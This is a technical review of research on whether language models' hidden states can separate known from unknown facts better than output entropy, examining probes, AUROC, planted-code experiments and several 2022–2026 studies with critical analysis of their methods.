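# Can a language model's hidden states separate known from unknown facts when its output confidence does not?

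## What a model computes, what it outputs, and what counts as knowing a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces an answer by choosing one token, appending it to the text and running the computation again. The procedure is the same whether or not the training text contained the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) includes the questions "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is a famous basketball player born on 30 December 1984, while Brown does not exist.

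Developers train many chat models to decline questions like the one about Brown. A model that does not decline will produce a birth date for him that is as fluent and specific as the one for James, and it may put nearly all its probability on that date. Researchers call a fluent, specific and false answer a hallucination. When the model is nearly certain of a hallucination, neither a reader nor a program monitoring the model's confidence can tell it from a correct answer. But the network computes many intermediate numbers before it computes the probabilities, and the question is whether those numbers differ between James and Brown when the confidence does not.

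Reading the intermediate numbers requires access to the network itself, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights. The evidence also comes mostly from models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### From a question to a probability

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how a model processes a question. The model splits the question into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms the result, and the layer adds both blocks' outputs to the vector. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position.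 *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with 36 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. A 15-token question produces 540 hidden states in this model, or just over a million numbers.

A model has many hidden states, so "the hidden state" can mean different things in different studies. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues read the vector at the last token of the person's name, before the model has produced any answer. Liang and colleagues read the final layer at the point where the model is about to produce the first character of the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) runs a finished response through a second model and averages that model's vectors at one layer over all the response's tokens.

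To choose the next token, the model passes the final hidden state at the last position, h, to the output layer. This layer holds one fixed list of weights, u_i, for each token i in the vocabulary, and computes a score for that token as a dot product, z_i = h · u_i. The scores are called logits. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. If there were only two possible tokens, a gap of 4.6 between their logits would give the higher one a probability of 0.99. The probabilities sum to one, so none is left over to represent "no answer available". A refusal is itself a string of tokens and shares the total probability with the dates. A large logit gap in favor of a date for Wilson Brown gives that date high confidence,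 regardless of what produced the gap.

The usual one-number summary of confidence is output entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An even split gives 0.69 nats. Liang and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, which give 0.081 and 1 bit for the same two cases. Studies of confident errors, meaning wrong answers with entropy below a set cut-off, usually put the cut-off at 0.1. With two candidate tokens, the unit slightly changes the top probability this corresponds to, which is about 0.98 if the cut-off is in nats and about 0.987 if it is in bits.

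Entropy is the same whether the 0.99 probability is on the right token or a wrong one. It also rises for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, a model may put nearly all its probability on one date for James's birthday, but split it between answers that start with "December" and answers that start with "30". *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mentions this difference between confidence in wording and confidence in meaning as a possible reason why token probabilities work poorly for free-form answers.

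The output layer usually preserves the information in the hidden state it receives. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so its output layer produces about 150,000 logits from 2,048 numbers. Someone with all the logits and the layer's weights could in general solve for the hidden state. Information is lost when a single number, such as entropy or the gap between the two highest logits, replaces the full list. So a claim that hidden states separate known from unknown facts when "the output" cannot is a claim about particular summaries of the output, and its strength depends on how good those summaries were.

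### Reading a hidden state, and scoring the reading

The standard instrument is a probe, a small classifier fitted to hidden states. Researchers put a set of questions to the model, save a hidden state for each, label each answer right or wrong, fit the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. The commonest kind is logistic regression, which computes

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

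where the weights w and the constant b come from fitting. The core of this is again a dot product with h. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues observe, one can regard the output layer itself as a probe whose classes are the vocabulary's tokens. A probe for errors adds one more readout of the same form, fitted to a different target.

The probe is deliberately simple, because one with several layers could compute the answer itself from simpler information in the hidden state, and its success would then be weak evidence of what the model had already computed. *Grounding Probes* gives this reason for its linear design, in which rescaling, dimension reduction and classification combine into one dot product that takes under half a millisecond. Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns in its training data, and one check is to retrain it on randomised labels and measure how well it performs.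 Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues add that even a highly accurate probe shows only that hidden states correlate with the label, not that the model uses that information when it produces its answer.

Some readouts need no fitted classifier. One is the geometric margin, the distance from a hidden state to the nearest stored average state of a fact the model knows. Every readout gives each answer a score, which has to be compared with entropy on equal terms. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors, uses AUROC as its primary metric. *D²HScore* (2025) writes it as a count over pairs, which is easy to calculate by hand.

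Suppose a detector scores five answers. The two errors get 0.90 and 0.30, and the three correct answers get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair an error with a correct answer. The error at 0.90 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the error at 0.30 scores higher than two of them. The error scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would get 1.

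AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 because identical scores cannot rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

AUROC is also an average, so it can hide the cases that matter most to someone who wants no errors. Liang and colleagues therefore also report the share of correct answers that the detector rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch every hallucination. In the five-answer example, the threshold must drop to 0.30, so the detector also rejects the correct answer at 0.40, which is one of three correct answers. Now suppose there are 100 errors and 100 correct answers, and 99 of the errors score above every correct answer while one scores below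 them all. AUROC is 0.99, but catching the last error means rejecting all 100 correct answers.

If catching every error also means flagging a share c of the correct answers, then the remaining share, 1 − c, scores below every error, and AUROC must be at least 1 − c. A low c therefore guarantees a high AUROC, but c can be large even when AUROC is high. This can happen with entropy, where a few wrong answers with entropy near zero are enough to make c large. However, c depends on the single error that is hardest to catch, so one mislabelled answer can move it from 0 to 1, and adding errors to the test set can raise it but never lower it. *D²HScore* defines a less strict measure, the share of correct answers flagged when 95% of errors are caught. In the example with 100 errors, its value would be zero.

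### When does a model know a fact?

All these measures need labels, and the labels depend on what the experimenter means by "known". The simplest definition is one correct answer. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe their category of factual associations as knowledge that the model reliably stores, but they assign the label from a single greedy answer, built from the most probable token at each step. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues require slightly more, and they label people and films instead of facts. They count an entity as known if the model gets at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it gets them all wrong, and they discard the cases in between. They acknowledge that lucky guesses and failures of recall will put some entities in the wrong group.

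A stricter approach repeats the question. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to a model with ten different sets of worked examples in front of it. For each set they took the greedy answer and 16 random samples, and sorted the facts into four categories:

| Category | Rule | Example question (correct answer) |
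|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but some random sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

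*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses the scheme, with 20 prompt variations. The last row shows a weakness in it. Kansas, Nebraska and Maryland each have a place named Benedict, as does Hubbard County, Minnesota, so the "Unknown" label may reflect an ambiguous question more than a gap in the model's knowledge.

Varying the examples in front of a question is still a mild test, because the question does not change. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reserves the word "knowledge" for information that a model has abstracted from the wording in which it appeared. Reproducing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" would only be memorisation. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) turn a similar distinction into two tests. A model encodes a fact if, in at least one context that closely resembles the original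 source, more than half of its gradable responses correctly supply the missing piece. It knows the fact only if it meets the same threshold on each of four questions, which cover two phrasings and both directions. By these rules, a model encodes a fact without knowing it if, for example, it correctly says where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fails when asked which famous band first played there.

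*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge without requiring the model to produce the answer. It takes a set of plausible answers to a question, pairs each correct one with each incorrect one, and defines knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If "Paris" outscores both "London" and "Rome", but "the city of Paris" outscores only "Rome", the model's knowledge of the French capital is three quarters. The calculation resembles AUROC, but it compares answers to the same question, whereas a hallucination detector compares answers to different questions. Scores from token probabilities measure what *Inside-Out* calls external knowledge, and scores from hidden states measure internal knowledge, so a model can know more by one score than by the other.

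All of these methods infer what a model knows from its behaviour or from scores. The alternative is to control what the model learns. Liang and colleagues trained a model on 1,600 made-up identifiers, E000000 to E001599, each paired with a random five-digit code. These facts count as known because the model was trained on them and a test confirmed that it recalled them. The code for E002000 is unknown because it never appeared in training, and a random guess would be right about once in 90,000 tries. Facts from real text can't be labelled this reliably. Li and colleagues note that some benchmarks count questions drawn from Wikipedia as known, although a model does not retain everything in its training data.

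Invented facts give clean labels but are less realistic than real ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues considered using them in their experiments but decided against it. Facts about invented subjects represent only a small part of what models lack, because most new facts concern subjects already in a model's training data. For example, a model may have plenty of information about a politician but none about where he was born. Invented facts about real subjects may instead overwrite something the model had learned.

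### Three questions that are easy to merge

Whether a model holds a fact, whether its answer is correct, and whether a statement is true are separate questions that can have different answers even in ordinary cases. Studies of hidden states often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Cheang and colleagues use the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", whose correct completion is Honolulu. If a model answers Chicago here but Honolulu under most other phrasings, it has learned the fact even though this answer is wrong. A model can also answer correctly without having learned the fact. For example, it can often guess which country a village is in from the spelling of the village's name. A sentence is true or false regardless of who wrote it, so a researcher can have a model process "Paris is the capital of Italy" and read its hidden states without asking for an answer.

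Planted codes make the distinctions hard to see. For E000000, holding the fact and answering correctly are nearly the same thing, and the code is "true" only in the sense that the training set contained it. A model trained on real text can also learn something false. If thousands of pages repeat a popular misconception, the model may give it as the answer however the question is phrased. The four-category scheme will then classify the fact as Unknown, together with facts the model has learned nothing about.

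Cheang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Associated hallucinations come from a strong learned link to the subject, as when a model outputs that Obama was born in Chicago. Unassociated hallucinations lack such a link, as when it outputs that Brenda Johnston, an obscure person, was born in Portland. A readout that detected only whether training had covered the subject could separate planted from unplanted identifiers with a perfect AUROC, but it would catch only the Portland error.

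## Controlled experiments with invented facts

Liang and colleagues used their 1,600 planted codes to compare hidden states with output entropy. In their main test, hidden states perfectly separated planted codes from codes the model had made up, while using entropy to catch every made-up code meant rejecting 99.5% of the correct ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how the model learned the codes and what the hidden-state method needed in advance.

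### Planting 1,600 codes

Liang and colleagues stored the codes for identifiers E000000 to E001599 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the chat version of the 36-layer model, by training adapters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights for a network whose original weights stay fixed. In the kind they used, called LoRA, a weight matrix W becomes

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts 32,768 numbers and leaves 4.2 million alone. The output layer also stays fixed. Whatever the model learns about the codes therefore has to act through its hidden states.

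They tried four adapters. The "QK" adapter changes which earlier tokens the attention blocks draw on, "VO" changes what the blocks copy from those tokens, "MLP" changes the feed-forward blocks, and "Full" changes all of these. Each adapter learned all 1,600 codes, but at different speeds, with MLP taking 8,260 training steps and QK taking 30,620. This fits the common view that feed-forward blocks store most facts. The main results come from an MLP adapter.

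The variety of wordings in training mattered more than where the adapter was placed. In one version, every training example used the same template, built around "What is E000000's code?" These models recalled every code when prompted in that wording, but none when the word order changed or the prompt was just the identifier. By Calderon and colleagues' criteria, such a model encodes the codes without knowing them. The other version used 53 templates, including instructions, sentences to complete and questions with an irrelevant opening such as "The weather is nice today." A model trained this way also answered prompts in wordings it had never seen.

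Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found much the same with 100,000 invented people. When the training text described each person once, in a fixed order, the model could later answer only 9.7% of questions about them. When it described each person five times, with different wording and shuffled sentences, the model could answer over 96.6%.

Liang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the 53-template training included refusals. They report in one place that it included none, and in another that it included 1,000 examples of unknown identifiers with a refusal as the answer. This matters because such examples would directly train the model to process known and unknown identifiers differently. If the training included them, they did not stop the model from inventing codes.

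### Known facts as places that attract the hidden state

Liang and colleagues borrow their explanation from dynamical systems. A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor and the bowl is its basin. On their account, training on a fact creates something like a basin in the space of hidden states. Different questions about E000000 start at different points in that space, and the layers move them all to roughly the same point. E002000 has no basin of its own, so the hidden state drifts when the model is asked about it. The output layer turns the hidden state into digits wherever it ends up.

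The marble analogy is loose, because a marble moves under one rule throughout while each of the 36 layers applies a different update, but one experiment fits it. Liang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors for the input tokens and checked whether the model still recalled the code. They first set the noise in each coordinate to 0.5% of the typical vector length, which adds up to about 23% of the vector's length across 2,048 independent coordinates. The 53-template MLP model made no errors at this level, and the single-template one erred about 4% of the time. With 1% noise in each coordinate, the error rates rose to about 6% and 91%. Recall of the codes therefore seems to tolerate some noise, and more of it after varied training.

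Other researchers use the idea of basins differently. In *Hallucination Basins* (2026), hallucinations sit at the bottom of the basins, and pushing a factual hidden state towards one makes a false answer more likely. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes one basin for the right answer and another for the wrong one, with the wrong one harder to leave. These accounts conflict with the idea that hallucinations occur when there is no basin, although they may describe different kinds of error. The usefulness of geometric margin doesn't depend on which account is right, since computing it requires only distances.

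To compute it, Liang and colleagues first average the final-layer hidden states for a few standard wordings of each planted question. This gives 1,600 centres, m_1 to m_1600. For a new question with hidden state h, read just before the first digit of the answer, they calculate

margin = distance from h to the nearest centre

centre gap = distance to the second-nearest centre − distance to the nearest

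A known fact should give a low margin and a large centre gap.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the model knows two facts, with centres A = (−3, 0) and B = (3, 0). The code for A starts with 4 and the code for B with 7. The output layer's weights are (−1, 0) for the digit 4 and (1, 0) for the digit 7. A question about A produces the hidden state (−3, 1), and a question about an unknown identifier produces (−3, 8).

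| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (−3, 1) | (−3, 8) |
| Distance to A | 1 | 8 |
| Distance to B | 6.1 | 10 |
| Margin | 1 | 8 |
| Centre gap | 5.1 | 2 |
| Logits for 4 and 7 | 3 and −3 | 3 and −3 |
| Probability of 4 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |

Entropy is 0.017 nats in both cases, well below the usual cut-off for counting an error as confident. The two hidden states differ only in the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output in this example. In a real model, almost all of the hidden state affects the output, but two hidden states can still be far apart and give the same entropy.

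### What margin caught and entropy missed

Liang and colleagues tested the 53-template MLP model on 450 questions of five kinds. The averages were as follows.

| Question | Number | Correct | Entropy | Margin | Centre gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted identifier | 200 | 100% | 0.000 | 22.0 | 111.4 |
| Planted identifier, new wording | 50 | 100% | 0.000 | 34.9 | 97.3 |
| Planted identifier, prompt gives a different code | 50 | 32% | 0.111 | 102.2 | 39.5 |
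| Untrained identifier | 100 | 0% | 0.382 | 133.1 | 9.4 |
| Untrained identifier, prompt gives the code | 50 | 0% | 0.486 | 149.8 | 4.1 |

Margin had an AUROC of 0.993 for telling wrong answers from right ones, and entropy had 0.968. Adding entropy and four other signals to margin raised its AUROC to 0.994. Although margin and entropy both scored high and differed by only 0.025, entropy rejected 99.5% of correct answers and margin rejected none.

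The AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.968 cover all 450 questions, but the rejection rates cover only the 200 questions about planted identifiers (first row) and the 100 about untrained identifiers (fourth row). Margin made no mistakes on those 300 questions, so its AUROC there is 1.000, while entropy's is 0.981. Every planted identifier had a margin below 32 and every untrained one had a margin above 104, so any threshold between those values separates the two groups.

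Entropy's 99.5% rejection rate depends on the one error that is hardest to catch. About 13% of the 100 errors had entropy near zero, and the lowest had less entropy than 199 of the 200 correct answers. Of the 20,000 pairings of a correct answer with an error, entropy puts about 380 in the wrong order, and that one made-up code accounts for up to 199 of them. Barring ties, a monitor allowed to miss five errors would need to reject at most 36 correct answers, or 18%. Margin is still clearly better on these questions, but the gap between 99.5% and none mostly reflects the requirement to catch every error. A different sample of 100 untrained identifiers might have given entropy a much lower rejection rate.

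The AUROC on the full set of 450 also hides a weakness of margin. When the prompt contradicted a planted code, the model got 16 of 50 answers right, and neither margin nor the other signals read at that one point reliably separated the right answers from the wrong ones (every AUROC was below 0.75). Those 16 right and 34 wrong answers form only 544 of the nearly 49,000 right-wrong pairs in the full set. Ordering all 544 wrongly instead of correctly would lower margin's full-set AUROC by only about 0.011.

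### Where the separation fails

Contradictions are hard to detect with margin because the model has learned the fact. In 96% of these cases, the nearest centre was the one for the identifier in the question, so the hidden state correctly indicated that training had covered it. The errors arose later, as the model produced the code. For example, when a prompt gave the code for E000836 as 98255, one single-template model produced 98259, taking the first four digits from the prompt and getting the last one wrong. Liang and colleagues tracked the hidden state of a similar model from digit to digit. At the first digit, it was slightly closer to the state expected from the stored code than to the one expected from the prompt, but by the fourth or fifth digit it was closer to the one expected from the prompt. A measurement taken before the first digit therefore cannot show whether the model will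 end up following the stored code or the prompt.

The last row of the table points to a related problem. With the adapter off, the model copies a code from the prompt more than 99% of the time, but with this adapter on, it never did so for an untrained identifier. Margin was high for these wrong answers, so a monitor would have been right to flag them. But margin measures distance to stored facts and doesn't account for answers the model reads from its prompt. If the model had copied the codes correctly, margin would presumably still have been high, and the monitor would have flagged correct answers.

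Liang and colleagues found a more damaging result in the single-template models when they measured how well margin separated planted from untrained identifiers as the number of planted codes grew.

| Planted codes | MLP | Full | QK | VO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.948 | 0.719 | 0.871 | 0.983 |
| 100 | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.422 | 0.847 |
| 400 | 0.476 | 0.434 | 0.755 | 0.621 |
| 1,600 | 0.434 | 0.536 | 0.602 | 0.649 |

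At 1,600 codes, the MLP adapter's AUROC is 0.434, slightly worse than guessing. A Full adapter with four times the rank did worse, at 0.310, so untrained identifiers usually landed closer to a stored centre than planted ones did. Yet the single-template models with 1,600 codes recalled every code in the wording they had trained on. A model can evidently produce planted answers with perfect accuracy even when this measurement of its hidden states gives no sign that they are planted.

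Liang and colleagues suggest that the space becomes crowded as facts accumulate. Crowding can't be the full explanation, because the 53-template MLP adapter held the same number of codes and separated them perfectly. They conclude that varied wording produces distinct centres. If so, margin may work for facts that appeared in many forms in training and fail for those that appeared only once or always in the same sentence, which are also the facts a user would most want to check.

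The choice of layer also matters. Liang and colleagues trained another adapter alongside a self-monitoring network and computed margin at every depth. The AUROC for planted against untrained identifiers was 0.5 at the input, 0.952 at layer 24 and 1.000 at layers 29 and 30, then fell to 0.915 at layer 33 and 0.725 at the last layer. In the main experiment, the AUROC at the last layer was 1.000. So the best layer differs between two adapters in the same model that hold the same kind of fact, and finding it requires questions with labelled answers. Liang and colleagues also conclude from the late peak that the model cannot use the signal to choose between memory and prompt in the same pass, because most of the layers that make that choice have already run when the signal appears.

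They also tried to build the monitoring into the model by attaching a small network to the final hidden state and training it, together with the adapter, to predict whether the answer would be right. The network's AUROC was 0.913, lower than the 0.953 of a similar network fitted afterwards to fixed hidden states. Margin's AUROC also fell, from 0.994 to 0.728, because the joint training had shifted the hidden states that stored the model's knowledge.

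In the same comparison, an ordinary linear probe on the unmodified hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, and entropy had 0.967. The probe used all 2,048 coordinates but did no better on these questions than a single number computed from the output, which counts against the broader claim about hidden states. Margin's advantage came from the 1,600 stored centres. With the second adapter, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.982 and entropy only 0.623, so the ranking of probes and entropy is not stable even within one paper.

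Training a network to predict margin worked better than training it on whether answers were right or wrong. When every untrained identifier had to be caught, the network's predictions kept 58.5% of correct answers, while entropy kept 5%. The network doesn't need to search through the centres for each new question, although its training used them. Its confidence output, which it learned in a final stage, inherited margin's failure to detect prompts that contradicted a planted code. It averaged 1.000 on those prompts, the same as on ordinary planted questions.

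### A list of names would also work

Anyone who can compute the 1,600 centres already has a list of the planted identifiers. Looking up the question's identifier in that list would separate planted from untrained ones perfectly, without access to the network. Even the list might be unnecessary, because the made-up codes that Liang and colleagues print as examples are all E002000 or higher. Every planted identifier is below E001600, so a single digit is enough to distinguish them.

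If all 100 untrained identifiers in the test follow this pattern, that digit could also explain the result. The hidden state for E002000 may lie far from all 1,600 centres because the digit 2 never appeared in that position during training, not because a code is missing. Leaving every tenth number between E000000 and E001599 out of training would have tested this.

Liang and colleagues also did not store a centre for E002000, which would have served as a second control. Each centre is an average over questions about one identifier, so another question about that identifier will tend to land near it, whether or not the model has a code to give. If later questions about E002000 landed close to its centre, a low margin would mean only that the name was on the list. The single-template models show that being on the list is not enough, since margin failed there even with all 1,600 planted codes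 listed. But those models could also recall the codes, so they do not show that knowing a code brings a hidden state close to its centre.

Researchers were already using distance from familiar data as a warning sign in 2018. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version from that year, which measures the distance from a hidden state to the average of the training data and adjusts for how widely the data spread in each direction. Such scores detect questions unlike those in training, so they will also appear to detect errors in a test where the model gets every familiar question right and every unfamiliar one wrong. Liang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 1.000 for margin on a set of real facts, where they again computed the centres from facts the model had answered correctly.

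### Harry Potter and the fictitious authors

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compared models' hidden states on questions about the Harry Potter novels with those on questions from TOFU, a benchmark on 200 authors made up by GPT-4. The study involved no training. It used ten chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and none of them answered a single TOFU question correctly.

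Peleg and colleagues measure how a model's hidden state changes when they replace the names in a text. They take a question with its correct answer and make a copy in which, for example, Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. They run both texts through the model, average each text's hidden states over all tokens at one layer, and subtract one average from the other. The difference vector should contain what the original names contributed, without the grammar and phrasing that both texts share. They split the 96 Harry Potter pairs and the 100 TOFU pairs into ten batches each, average the difference vectors in each batch, and scale each average to length 1.

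This leaves ten directions for each set. If θ is the angle between two of them, the main measures of disagreement are the averages, over all pairs of directions, of

1 − cos²θ and 2 − 2cosθ

Both are 0 when the directions coincide. At 60 degrees they are 0.75 and 1, and at right angles they are 1 and 2. Peleg and colleagues call this disagreement "activation fragmentation" and predict that it will be low for known topics and high for unknown ones.

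In all ten models, the Harry Potter directions agreed more than the TOFU ones. The effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 21.51 for the first measure and 18.91 for the second. Both are far above 0.8, the level that usually counts as large, partly because the standard deviation is across models and they varied little. The difference in the first measure was 0.686, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03. The effect size therefore measures how consistently the ten models showed the pattern. It does not measure accuracy on single questions, which the method cannot classify because it needs batches of questions on a topic.

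The numbers also depend heavily on the layer. For each measure, Peleg and colleagues used the layer that best separated Harry Potter from TOFU, and they acknowledge that a rule for choosing the layer without the labels would do worse. They found much smaller effects in their other analyses, which covered nine models.

| Analysis | 1 − cos²θ | 2 − 2cosθ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen for the largest separation | 21.51 | 18.91 |
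| Layer at 80% of each model's depth | 1.65 | 3.01 |
| Comparison that adds other known topics | 0.92 | 1.55 |
| Check on the number of batches, at ten | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The effects in the last row are not statistically significant. At layer 18, the effect on the first measure is reversed in two of the ten models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, where the Harry Potter directions differ more than the TOFU ones. The layer at 80% depth is the fairest choice because it needs no search within each model, and the effects there, 1.65 and 3.01, are still large. Some real difference between the two sets of questions remains after the correction.

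It is much less clear whether this is a difference in knowledge. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while 100 random TOFU questions will involve nearly 80 different authors. Peleg and colleagues also use one table of replacement names for all the Harry Potter pairs, so many of the difference vectors contain the same change, from Harry Potter to Alex Ryden. In TOFU, each author gets a different replacement. Difference vectors will be similar if the names are the same each time and dissimilar if they vary, even in a model trained on neither set. The name table by itself would therefore produce something close to the result that Peleg and colleagues attribute to knowledge.

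Their further tests do not settle this. They repeated the comparison with other Harry Potter questions and with Star Wars, and both separated from TOFU, but each comparison again sets a single world against many authors. They also trained a classifier on the measures from all but one model and tested it on the remaining one. It labelled all 18 sets of questions correctly, but it could have done so by detecting which sets had a common subject. A fairer test would compare many real authors with many invented ones. TOFU includes a set of questions about real authors, as *KUDA* (2026) notes. It also has 20 questions for each invented author, so a test could also compare one real author with one invented author.

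The average length of the difference vectors was 17% to 36% greater for Harry Potter than for TOFU in all ten models. A common subject cannot directly explain this difference, because length does not depend on whether the vectors point the same way. However, the swap left 17 of the 100 TOFU pairs and 11 of the 96 Harry Potter pairs unchanged, which by itself would make the Harry Potter average about 7% greater. Another possible explanation is that the Harry Potter texts contain more names to replace.

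The Harry Potter questions are also only loosely "known", since the models answered between 4% and 32% of them correctly. Peleg and colleagues include the right answer in the text they run through each model, so the hidden states do not come from recalling it. At most, the method detects that the topic appeared in a model's training data.

### Matched names and matched questions

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing one topic against many. It tests four Polish Bielik models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category has 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones that sound plausible in Polish. Every question about a person is worded "Who is X? Answer in one sentence", so only the name varies.

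Before the model produced any answer, a linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Two measures that need no training, based on how concentrated activity is inside the feed-forward blocks, reached 0.95 to 1.00. Brzezinka also checked simpler explanations. The number of tokens in a name gave an AUROC of at most 0.68. Picking the best layer after shuffling the labels gave about 0.70 to 0.74 at the 95th percentile, which indicates how much layer selection can raise the score by chance. Famous and obscure real names separated just as well, at 0.96 to 1.00, so the signal is not merely a reaction to strings that nobody has used.

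Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found the same in the 26-layer Gemma 2-2B, using 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards, while the entropy of the five most likely tokens near the end of the network had an AUROC of 0.913. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer had run, gave 83% accuracy. Recognising a name seems to take much less computation than recognising the planted codes, for which margin became reliable only around layer 24 of 36.

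Recognition was also a poor guide to accuracy. For the athletes, Brzezinka collected five answers per name and had another model grade them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, but under strict grading it got all five answers right for none of the 42 famous ones. The 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. A typical wrong answer identified the athlete correctly and then added a championship he never won. Within the famous group, the measures of concentration were no better than first-token entropy at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The linear probe reached 0.93 in its best case and in another did worse than the shuffled labels. Repeated sampling, which checks whether the five answers agree in meaning, reached 0.87. Of the 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, two were refusals and one was hedged.

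## Probe studies on facts learned in pretraining

Nearly all the facts a model can state come from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Unlike planted codes, these facts come without reliable labels. The questions a model gets right also tend to differ in subject, wording and difficulty from those it gets wrong, and a probe can exploit any of these differences. On such facts, hidden states usually separate right from wrong answers better than output measures do, but the advantage in AUROC ranges from zero to about 0.4.

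### Early methods, 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then evaluate it. They measured P(True), the probability a model puts on "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any proposed answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. P(True) is an output measure, so it is a baseline that probes of hidden states should outperform. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) later measured AUROCs for P(True) from 0.44 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions.

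In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small network to label sentences true or false from the hidden states a language model computes while processing them. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the network had three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and Azaria and Mitchell fitted it at five depths of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. Its accuracy averaged 71% to 83%, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The test sentences came from a dataset, so the result concerns the truth of given statements more than errors in a model's own answers.

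Repeated sampling provides another output measure. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to separate doubt about an answer from doubt about its wording. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, compute it in three steps. The model answers the same question ten times with random sampling. A second model then groups the answers, putting two in the same cluster if each implies the other. The last step is the entropy of the clusters, where p_k is the share of answers in cluster k:

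semantic entropy = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers Paris six times, Lyon three times and Nice once. The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, regardless of how many ways it phrased "Paris". The semantic entropy would be 0 if the model answered Paris all ten times, but also if it answered Lyon all ten times. Semantic entropy therefore misses errors that a model makes consistently.

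Estimating semantic entropy from ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, so Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether it would be high or low. The probes' AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, and they worked almost as well at the end of the question, before the model had produced any answer. Some of the highest scores came from a dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could score well just by recognising the type of question. Giving Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer was a better test. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

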